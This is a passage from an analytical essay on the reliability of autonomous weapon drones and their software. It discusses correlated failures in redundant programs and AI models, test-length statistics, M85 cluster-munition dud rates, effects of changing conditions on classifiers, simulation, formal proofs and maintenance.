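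About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of these comparisons. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way.

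Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked without proper development standards, that 200 tests were far too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small for solutions to differ much. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

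Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The UCLA program cited as larger had 1,288 lines, while theirs averaged 554, and both were tiny by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which gave programmers less freedom to differ.

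Knight and Leveson's best argument was that the critics had counted identical faults instead of failures on the same input. A vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. The critics also had not published a statistical test of independence. A NASA team that included one of them, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion they had.

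The reply answers the attack on the independence result well, but it does not show how far the result extends. Knight and Leveson accepted that students are not professionals and that another problem might give different results. They also did not claim that voting was useless. A single program failed in 700 cases per million, while three programs deciding by majority failed in about 40, so voting made the software about 17 times more reliable. The published failure counts imply that if the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million cases, making the software over 600 times more reliable than a single program.

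Testing cannot easily justify the more optimistic figure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. At that level, joint failures should be so rare that testers would be unlikely to see one.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains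 them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program that failed 10,469 times exaggerates this improvement. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program but does little about a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

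Most of the large studies of this question use language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So if an army buys the best model from each of two rival firms and has them check each other, each may fail to catch the other's errors.

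Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Running the same model again is also a weak check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that process images and text on a path-following task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

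Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how correlation affects joint error. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that are each wrong once in 100 times, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, will be wrong together about once in 370, compared with once in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation between models from different families, using one way of reading their internal activity. Models from the same family averaged 0.36. Yet mixing families cut joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models, joint errors rose slightly. Choosing more accurate models mattered more than choosing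 unrelated ones.

Image classifiers are closer to a drone's seeker. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five network designs on one collection of skin images. All five misclassified the same 823 images, when chance would have produced about three at most. The shared training data may be partly to blame, but six experienced dermatologists also got only about 30% of a sample of these images right, compared with 66% for images that every network had classified correctly. Some of the images were blurred, and another network can't supply information that an image lacks.

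Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, had more success in a driving simulator. One detector with one camera was wrong about 19% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. Five different detectors viewing the same images were all wrong about only 4%. Using one detector with five cameras spread over 1.2 metres reduced the figure from 19% to 10%. Combining closely related detectors generally helped less.

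These are best-case figures, because a designer would still need a way to tell which detector was right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes the same limit for 67 language models. No method of choosing among their answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. In the simulator, the share of objects that every version got right also fell from 81% to 63% with five detectors, so a drone that required unanimity would pass up many real targets.

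### One fault in every copy

Having many weapons also gives an army backups. If one soldier's rifle jams, the rest of the squad can keep firing. Suppose that each of 200 rifles has a 1% chance of jamming in an hour of fighting, independently of the others. About two will jam in an average hour, and ten or more will jam in fewer than one hour in 20,000.

Suppose that 200 drones share a fault, and that on one evening in 100 some condition triggers it in all of them. The average is again two failures per evening, but all 200 happen on the same evening and none on the other 99. A unit is therefore much less likely to learn of the fault from experience. Fifty hours of fighting would produce about a hundred jams, whereas the drone unit would have a 61% chance of getting through fifty evenings without seeing the fault.

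A sandstorm or a bad batch of ammunition can also stop many rifles in the same hour, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. But drones with the same fault will not necessarily fail together, since only one of them may encounter a bus with a loaded roof. They fail together only if something triggers the fault in all of them, as happened when eight F-22s crossed the International Date Line. Low sun along a whole front could do this, as could a decoy that fools their shared classifier. The decoy is the most worrying because an enemy who finds one that works will want to use it against as many drones as possible.

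Every drone in use could therefore fail at once. Officials who approved a trial with ten drones would need to reassess the risk before the army launched a thousand, even if the software had not changed. One advantage of shared software is that a single correction can repair every copy once engineers know what is wrong.

### Making the copies differ

A different sensor can supply information that the camera lacks. When low sun has spoiled the camera's picture, a thermal imager or radar might still distinguish a bus from a launcher, but a second network given the same picture could not be relied on to do so. The extra sensor adds weight, cost and power consumption. It will not help if engineers trained both systems on too narrow a range of civilian vehicles, or if an enemy builds a decoy with the right shape and heat.

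Training a second model on different data doesn't require another sensor on the drone, but a second team has to collect and label the data, and the resulting model may be worse. Suppose two models are each wrong once in 100 times and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will be wrong together about once in 270 times. If one is replaced with a model that is wrong four times in 100, both will be wrong together about once in 180 times, even if the correlation falls to 0.26. Neither model will be dependable in conditions that both teams left out of their data.

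An army could give each model to half the fleet instead of fitting both to every drone. If the models had different faults, the worst evening would bring 100 failures instead of 200, but bad evenings might come twice as often because there would be two sets of faults to trigger.

A simple rule is easier to examine than a second model. For example, the drone could attack only if a separate receiver also detects a launcher's radio signal. Engineers can read the rule and list the ways the receiver can fail, and low sun will not affect the receiver. If the classifier mistakes one bus in 100 for a launcher, and the receiver wrongly reports a signal near one bus in 20, the drone will attack one bus in 2,000, provided that the errors are unrelated. However, the drone will not attack launchers that keep radio silence. A bus parked beside a transmitting launcher would still be in danger, because the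 receiver would correctly detect the launcher's signal. A rule based on the same camera, such as a minimum vehicle length, would add less protection, since glare could also spoil the measurement and some buses are as long as launchers.

When used as checks, all three measures make the drone hold its fire if the evidence conflicts, much as the Gothenburg signals turned red. This suits a drone hunting for launchers, but works much less well for a ship's missile defences, because holding fire may mean losing the ship.

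Staggered updates limit how many drones a fault in new software can affect at first. If an army updates 20 of its 200 drones first, a new fault can affect only those 20 during the trial. However, the other 180 keep any old faults for longer, and crews have to work with two versions at once. The trial also has to last long enough for the conditions that trigger the fault to occur. If they occur on one evening in 100, a two-week trial has only about a 13% chance of revealing the fault before the other 180 drones receive it.

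## Measuring how often a weapon fails before it is fielded

A fault that appears on one evening in 100 will probably not appear in a two-week trial. Testers can use the same arithmetic to work out how long a trial must last before a clean result is good evidence of reliability.

### How many trials a test needs

Let R be the probability that a weapon works in one trial, such as a single shot or a single attack. The probability that it works in all of n independent trials is Rⁿ. A weapon that works 99% of the time will get through ten trials without a failure about nine times in ten, while one that works 90% of the time will do so about one time in three. Ten trials without a failure are therefore only weak evidence that a weapon's reliability is 99% rather than 90%.

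Testers usually want a run so long that a weapon with a reliability of only R would complete it no more than 5% of the time. That means Rⁿ must be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, which testers round up:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The number of trials a weapon must pass without a failure is roughly three divided by the highest failure rate testers will accept. When a weapon passes, testers say they have shown reliability R with 95% confidence. This means that a weapon less reliable than R would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that the tested weapon has a 95% chance of being that reliable.

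A weapon that meets the requirement can still fail this test. One that fails once in 200 uses has half the failure rate that a 99% requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon would have to fail only once in about 5,800 uses. Testers can instead allow some failures and run more trials. In *M85*, a study of an artillery bomblet, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) calculate that showing 99% reliability takes 473 trials with one failure, 628 with two and 773 with three.

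All these numbers depend on three assumptions:

- The trials are independent.
- The weapon does not change during the test or afterwards.
- The conditions in the test match the conditions of use.

Software testing can easily break the first assumption. Flying a drone past the same bus 299 times in the same light is much closer to running one trial than 299. Updating the software breaks the second assumption, so strictly speaking, each new version of a target classifier needs its own 299 trials.

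Software is easier to test repeatedly, which partly offsets this disadvantage. Firing a bomblet destroys it, whereas engineers can run a new classifier overnight on every recording they have kept. All copies of the classifier are also identical, so a result for one holds for the rest in the same conditions. Shells vary more because they come from different production lots and are stored in different depots for different lengths of time. The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy, and mechanical weapons violate it too.

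### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Cluster munitions scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Those that land without exploding, called duds, can kill people long after a war. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 bomblet to leave fewer duds. Its fuze should set it off on impact, and if that fails, a slow-burning backup should set it off a few seconds later. The type of 155-millimetre shell that King and colleagues studied carries 49 M85s.

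| Where the figure comes from | Share of duds |
|---|---|
| Claims by manufacturers and armies | Under 1% |
| British acceptance tests | 0.74% |
| British stock, fired in Norway in 2005 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stock, fired in Norway in 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon after the 2006 war | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

When British artillery fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail to explode, leaving about 760 duds. A bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total, but nobody kept systematic records.

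Norway tested the M85 much more carefully in 2006. A howitzer fired 192 shells from 17 and 21 kilometres onto a flat field of sand and gravel, where acoustic and optical sensors recorded each explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 were duds, or 1.1%. Norway had set a limit of 1%, and even a test this large could not show whether the M85 met it, because bomblets that failed exactly 1% of the time would leave 104 or more duds in about one such test in six. Bomblets from the same shell also share its spin and propellant charge, so they are not fully independent trials.

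In Lebanon, the researchers had to estimate failure rates from what remained on the ground. A clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for duds, then used empty shell casings and base parts to estimate how many shells had landed. At the second site, they attributed 17 duds to three shells, which had carried 147 bomblets in total, giving the 11.5% failure rate. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. Including those would have raised the rate at the third site from 12.2% to 25%.

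The three rates cover only about eight shells, and the sites were listed because somebody had reported duds there, so fields where every M85 exploded were left out. King and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present 10% as an average for the whole war. Østern also worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation that opposes these weapons.

But the choice of sites can't explain the whole difference. If bomblets failed independently 1% of the time, three shells would leave 17 duds less than once in a trillion attempts. Either the rate in Lebanon was far above 1%, or something the Norwegian test had not reproduced made many bomblets in the same shells fail together.

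Some of the dud bomblets had damaged fuzes because they had scraped against their neighbours as they left the spinning shell. Others had collided in the air or lost the ribbon that helps to arm them. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which makes some of this damage more likely. In Norway, the dud rate rose from 0.92% with a smaller charge to 1.47% with a larger one. Some armies, including Israel's, have guns that can use a larger charge than the Norwegian howitzer could.

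The hard gravel also made a weakness in the backup harder to detect, because it set off the impact fuzes so dependably that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets needed the backup. It failed in nine of them. In Lebanon, about half the duds were fully armed, meaning that both the fuze and the backup had failed. Such duds made up about one in 1,000 of the bomblets fired in Norway and, if the overall dud rate in Lebanon was about 10%, about one in 20 of those fired in Lebanon.

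The ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard too, so soft ground doesn't explain the higher failure rate there. Gunner error is also unlikely, because the gunners were professionals under little fire. The Israeli bomblets were older than the Norwegian ones, but King and colleagues doubt that age mattered much. Trees may have mattered, since olive trees in Lebanon caught many bomblets. Norwegian testers had concluded that vegetation made no difference after they planted spruces on the range in 1999 and none caught a bomblet. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day because wind noise interfered with their acoustic sensors, so the limits of the equipment partly determined the weather in which they tested.

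The M85 is an extreme case. Bomblets are light, and a soft surface that would hardly affect a heavy shell can stop them from exploding. Norwegian People's Aid maintains in *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* that no newer bomblet has disproved the study, which influenced the treaty banning cluster munitions. That is hard to check because most manufacturers and armies do not release their test data. Still, the M85, a well-made weapon with no software, left roughly ten times as many duds as the tests had predicted, at least at the sites measured.

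Engineers have a partial remedy for mechanical weapons, which is to test them under harsh conditions. More spin damages more bomblets, and softer ground prevents more fuzes from working, so testers could fire the largest charge into mud and treat the result as a bad case. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually has no equivalent test. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would guess, and rarely because a measurable stress is too great.

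### What a change of conditions does to a classifier

Suppose a drone's classifier mislabels 1% of vehicles in clear desert and 20% in snow. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often the drone encounters each condition.

| Mix of desert and snow | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test, 95 to 5 | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% | 1.95% |
| Field, 50 to 50 | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% | 10.5% |
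| Field, 50 to 50, after a test without snow | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × unknown | No estimate |

Under the test's mix of conditions, the classifier would just meet a 2% error limit. In the field, its error rate would be more than five times as high. If the test had included no snow, even a million desert flights would not have revealed the classifier's error rate in snow.

Testers can deal with part of this by reporting a separate error rate for each condition, so that a commander can calculate the average for the place where the drone is going. But each condition then needs enough trials of its own. A test on 1,000 vehicles with the 95-to-5 mix includes only 50 in snow. Ten errors among those 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 34%, so the field rate could be between 5.5% and 17%. With twenty on-off conditions, showing 99% reliability in each of the 1,048,576 combinations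 would take more than 313 million trials. In practice, testers have to group conditions and assume that the classifier behaves similarly within each group.

The proportion of real targets matters too. If a classifier correctly labels 99% of launchers and 99% of other vehicles, then in a test where half the vehicles are launchers, 99% of those it labels as launchers will be launchers. In a district with 10 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles, the same classifier will find nearly all 10 launchers but also mislabel about 100 other vehicles, so only about one in eleven of its chosen targets will be a launcher.

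The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a similar warning about accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. A program that always predicted no imminent terrorist attack would be extremely accurate but useless. The guidebook recommends considering other measures, such as precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real positives that the program finds. In the example, precision falls from 99% to about 9% while recall stays at 99%.

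In 2021, a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a test that showed how much new conditions can affect a program's accuracy. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, engineers had given an experimental recognition program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was correct about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

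Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the result does not show which change made the program perform worse. Simpson also gave no score for the original conditions and said only that the program had done well in them. The confidence figure is the most useful part for drone designers, because a rule that a drone may attack only when it is at least 80% confident might have let many of these errors through.

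That program is now five years old, and armies rarely publish scores for newer ones. In March 2026 Air Force Times cited Pentagon figures, first reported in 2024, for Maven, an American system that helps staff find and choose targets. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts identified 84% correctly, but they presumably also do worse in bad weather, so a fair comparison would need their score in those conditions. Image recognition has also improved since the figures appeared, so they are not a reliable guide to today's error rates.

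Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, more recently told the same outlet that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He said it works better against large attacks in the open. The figure is his estimate and not the result of a controlled test, but a drone maker has little reason to understate how well the technology works. It covers targets that the software misses, but not mistaken attacks. His company leaves the final decision to an operator.

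The drop in performance depends more on what the classifier was trained on than on the weather. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats the training data as part of a system's operating environment, alongside physical conditions such as heat and vibration. On this view, a classifier trained without images of olive trees is outside its intended environment in an olive grove, even in mild weather. Someone has to work out these limits from the training set, because they aren't listed in a manual as a rifle's are.

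### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Besides creating conditions such as camouflage, the enemy can choose among natural ones. Suppose that snow falls on one day in 20 where the drone operates, just as in the 95-to-5 test. If the enemy learns that the drone performs poorly in snow and makes half its journeys on snowy days, the mix becomes 50 to 50 and the error rate rises to 10.5%. If the enemy travels only in snow, the rate is 20%. In both cases the test underestimates the error rate, even though it matches the local weather.

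Against an enemy like this, the average failure rate matters less than the failure rate in the worst condition tested. The rate in the field could be even higher, because a new kind of decoy can create a condition that no tester has tried.

Soldiers have long exploited the weaknesses of mechanical weapons, for example by attacking during a sandstorm, when the other side's rifles are likely to jam. But attackers can't cause a sandstorm, and it hinders them too. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to test thousands of pictures on its classifier in a workshop and keep the ones that fool it. The Department of Defense lists enemy reactions among the causes of drift, its term for a model's performance getting worse as the world around it changes. A good test result can therefore go out of date even if the weapon hasn't changed.

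Testers can have a team play the enemy and try to make the drone fail before a real enemy does. They need to keep this work separate from measuring the failure rate. If the team finds 40 failures in 100 attempts, that does not mean the drone fails 40% of the time, because the team chose the hardest cases it could think of. If it finds none, a more patient enemy may still discover a weakness. The search produces a list of conditions that deserve more trials.

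### What testing cannot establish

Very low failure rates are a separate problem, and it would remain even if the test conditions were perfect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993, start from the fact that a control program handles new inputs many times a second. If it fails on each input with probability p and handles K inputs an hour for t hours, the probability of at least one failure is

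1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

If a drone's classifier examines ten images a second during a half-hour flight, it examines 18,000 images. If it misreads one image in 10,000, with each error independent, and a single misreading is enough to start an attack, the drone will make a wrong attack on about 83% of its flights. The true figure could be much lower, because a sensible designer would require several images to agree, and because consecutive images are alike, so errors would cluster. Anyone who promises 99.99% reliability has to say whether that is per image, per vehicle or per flight. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest counting calls to the algorithm, or miles for driverless cars, instead of calendar time.

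Butler and Finelli considered systems, such as flight controls, that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a failure would be about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Engineers had hoped to save time with reliability growth models, which use the record of failures and corrections to predict how reliable a program will become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program still failed on 98% of its inputs after the first correction, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If this progress continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years.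 Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same thing in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also worried about the corrections, since a bad one can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. After the last correction, engineers have to run the program for a long time without a failure before they can trust it.

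They then asked what such a clean run is worth. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without a failure. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program can claim more, but that claim rests mostly on the belief and very little on the test.

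A manufacturer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If its last nine products all met the requirement, and we knew nothing about the manufacturer beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the probability that the tenth will meet it at 10/11, or about 91%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

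A drone could still be tested to the standard of a rifle, because both papers are about failure rates far lower than armies demand of most weapons. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have weaker safety requirements than comparable civil ones, partly because the advanced technology that makes faults more likely also protects the crew from the enemy. Showing that a drone attacks the wrong object in no more than one engagement in 10,000 would take 29,956 engagements without such an error, which would be expensive but would take far less than a million years.

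In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one useful case, though probably not practical in all. He adds that engineers who can measure it but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier work and complain that other writers credited them with fixed numerical limits. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

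They also warned in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the growth models to predict its reliability in another, because engineers did not know how to measure the difference between environments. This applies to ordinary failure rates as much as to extreme ones. A drone that passes 29,956 trials in the desert has shown 99.99% reliability there, but the trials do not show how reliable it would be elsewhere.

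### Simulated trials

A simulator running one engagement per second would finish 29,956 trials in a little over eight hours, without endangering a real bus. The Department of Defense's guidebook quotes the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the department, which recommends exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then using live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way.

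This check sets a limit of its own. The real drone can fail in a case where the simulated one also fails, or in a case where the simulated one succeeds. Its failure rate is therefore no higher than

simulated failure rate + share of cases where only the real drone fails

Suppose the simulator gives a failure rate of one in 10,000. Testers repeat 299 of its successful cases with a real drone and see no failures. This shows, with 95% confidence, that the real drone fails in less than 1% of the cases where the simulator predicts success. Adding the two rates gives an upper bound of about 1.01% on the overall failure rate. Running another million simulated engagements would hardly change this bound, because nearly all of it comes from the limited number of live trials. To support a claim of one in 10,000, testers need either tens of thousands of live comparisons or some other good reason to trust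 the simulator.

The guidebook warns that a learned component may respond to details that people would consider irrelevant, such as a texture that the simulator draws slightly wrong. Small errors in the timing of sensor signals can also change the result. The guidebook recommends running the drone's actual software on the processors it will use, because anything else could miss important failures. To do this, the army must have bought the rights to the software and must employ people who understand it.

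By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that faster computers had eased the problem of test length. They were now more concerned about the reliability of the test equipment and of the program that judges whether each result is correct. To test a drone, that program needs the right decision to compare with the drone's. The right decision is easy to specify when the simulator has placed a bus on the road, but it is harder to specify whether a lorry full of soldiers and refugees was a permitted target.

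A simulator is more dependable for finding possible failures. If the classifier fails in simulation when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon, testers can use their few live flights to test it at dawn. If the simulator is wrong about the effect of low sun, they will have wasted some flights, but they won't have approved a dangerous weapon because of inaccurate simulated images.

### Proving that software is correct

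Formal methods are techniques for proving that software has a given property. Engineers state the property, describe the program in mathematical terms, and either prove that the program always has the property or find a case in which it does not. This is possible because a program is an exact text, so mathematicians can reason about everything it is able to do. Mechanical parts don't allow this kind of proof. An engineer can calculate the strain on an extractor, but no calculation proves that a particular piece of steel has no hidden crack.

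Model checking examines every state that a model of a program can reach. It could be used, for example, to prove that the few lines of code that decide whether to arm a drone's warhead never arm it after an abort command has arrived. Testers could send the command at a thousand different moments and still miss the one at which two messages arrive together, but model checking would include that case. Because a successful proof does not rely on sampling, it does not carry a statistical confidence level such as 95%.

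But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. There could be a flawless proof that the drone described earlier continues its attack when it loses radio contact. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection in 1993, writing that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011 the two regretted that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

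The first difficulty in proving that a learned component works is specifying what to prove. Nobody can write a mathematical definition of every image that shows a bus, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a classifier. Engineers therefore prove narrower properties. For example, they might take one photograph of a bus and check whether any small change in brightness could change the label to "launcher".

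One way to answer is to follow a range of values through the network instead of a single image. A program takes the lowest and highest brightness each pixel may have and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could produce. It then uses those limits to calculate the limits for the next layer, and so on to the final scores. If the score for "bus" must lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and the score for "launcher" between 0.1 and 0.3, no permitted change can alter the label, because the highest possible launcher score is below the lowest possible bus score.

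If the two ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The limits may be too loose, or there may be a real image that fools the network. The program can divide the range into smaller pieces and try again, but in a large network the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Other methods turn the question into equations and inequalities and search for a solution. The Department of Defense points out that most of this reasoning uses exact numbers, but computers round them, and the rounding errors can build up.

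The guidebook's example of such a tool, from 2018, verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units. This shows that the approach can work, but the example is too old to indicate how large a network engineers could verify today. A more important obstacle than size is that a proof about one photograph covers only images very close to it. A photograph of a bus with luggage on its roof is not close to one of the same bus without luggage. Proofs about 10,000 photographs would show that slight changes in brightness can't change the labels the network gives them, which is worth knowing when an enemy may be looking for such changes, but they would not establish the network's error rate in a new town.

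Proof is more useful for the ordinary code around the classifier. Engineers can treat the classifier's answer as unknown and still prove that the warhead stays locked outside certain coordinates and that the drone never attacks without a second signal from the radio receiver. These proofs remain valid after the classifier is updated, as long as the surrounding code stays the same. However, they assume that the coordinates and the radio signal are correct, so they do not protect against false satellite signals.

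## Preventing failures by maintenance

Testers examine a weapon for a few weeks or months, but an army may keep it for decades. In that time springs weaken, propellant decays and dirt collects in the chamber. Preventive maintenance, which means cleaning, inspecting and replacing parts before they fail, keeps the weapon close to the state in which it passed its tests. Software can also need maintenance. It does not wear out, but it can become less reliable if errors build up in a computer that runs for too long, or if the world around it changes.

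### When replacing a part helps

Engineers describe ageing with the hazard rate, which is the rate at which items of a given age fail, counting only those that have lasted to that age. If 1,000 springs still work after 5,000 rounds and one of them breaks in the next ten rounds, the hazard rate at that age is about 1 in 10,000 per round. A common model of how this rate changes with age is the Weibull form:

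h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

- t is the item's age, in rounds, hours or any other measure of use.
- η sets the time scale. About 63% of items fail before they reach age η.
- k sets the shape. The hazard rate rises with age if k is above 1, stays constant if k is exactly 1, and falls if k is below 1.

The probability that an item survives to age t is e^(−(t/η)^k). Suppose that three kinds of spring all have an η of 10,000 rounds, and an armourer has to decide whether to replace a working spring after 5,000 rounds.

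| k | Hazard at 1,000 rounds (failures per million rounds) | Hazard at 5,000 rounds | Chance of failing in the next 5,000 rounds if kept | The same chance if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75 | 58% | 12% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 158 | 71 | 25% | 51% |

Replacement prevents many failures when k is 3. When k is 1, the new spring is exactly as likely to fail as the old one, so replacing it wastes a spring. When k is 0.5, replacing the spring doubles the risk. This usually happens because some springs leave the factory with defects and break early. A spring that has lasted 5,000 rounds is probably sound, but its replacement may be defective.

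A k above 1 is not quite enough to justify replacing parts by age. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* lists three conditions: the failure must come from wear or age, it must become more likely at an identifiable age, and a large proportion of the parts must survive to that age. In the example with a k of 3, 88% of the springs last 5,000 rounds, but only about 3% would be left to replace if the armourer waited until 15,000.

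### Cleaning, inspection and stored ammunition

Soldiers clean carbon and dirt out of a rifle after firing it, and more often in sandy places. The dirt builds up with use, so the hazard of a jam rises until the next cleaning lowers it. Cleaning therefore works for the same reason as replacing the spring whose k is 3. It can also introduce a fault, because a soldier may reassemble the rifle incorrectly.

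Armourers measure wear in a rifle's barrel and chamber with gauges, and replace a part when its wear passes a limit. When rifles wear at different speeds, this works better than replacing parts at a fixed age. Some equipment has sensors that record its use, so technicians can estimate how much longer each part will last.

Firing a shell destroys it, so technicians test a sample from each production lot. If 5% of a lot have become duds, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Shells in a lot come from the same materials and production run, so the sample is good evidence about the rest, provided they were all stored in similar conditions. Shells kept in a hot shipping container will age faster than those in a cool bunker. Chemists can also measure how much stabiliser, a substance that slows decay, remains in the propellant, which gives them a warning before any shell has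 failed.

### What airlines learned about age limits

Airlines once overhauled equipment at fixed ages. According to WBDG, an American guide to building design, people believed that more frequent overhauls protected better against failure. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines examined that belief in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study for the US Department of Defense. They concluded that age limits often help with simple items, which fail in only one or a few ways, but do little or nothing for complex items unless one kind of failure dominates.

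A complex item's parts wear out at different ages. Suppose a missile's guidance unit has a hundred parts and technicians replace each one when it fails. After a few years the unit contains a mixture of old and new parts, so the unit's age hardly helps predict its next failure.

Nowlan and Heap sorted the items they studied into six patterns, according to how the chance of failure changed with age. *The Six Failure Patterns*, an article from the maintenance company Fabrico, reports that only about 11% of the items had failures related to age. No schedule would have helped with most of these items, which weakens the usual contrast between machines that wear out on schedule and software that fails without warning. The figure comes from airliners, though, and is a percentage of the kinds of item, not of failures. A rifle has fewer and simpler parts, so age limits probably help with a larger share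 of them.

Reliability-centred maintenance, the method that came out of this work, starts from the consequences of each failure and then asks which of four tasks could prevent it:

1. Technicians inspect an item for signs that it is about to fail.
2. They overhaul it before it reaches a set age.
3. They discard it before it reaches a set age.
4. They test it for a failure that has already happened but that the crew would not have noticed.

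Testing for hidden failures matters a great deal for safety equipment. Suppose that the receiver for a drone's abort command fails on average once in 1,000 days, with a constant hazard rate. Replacing it early achieves nothing, because a new receiver is as likely to fail as an old one. Crews rarely send an abort command, so a failed receiver could go unnoticed for months. If technicians test it every 100 days, a failure will last about 50 days on average before they find it, and the receiver will be out of action about 5% of the time. Testing every ten days cuts this to about 0.5%.

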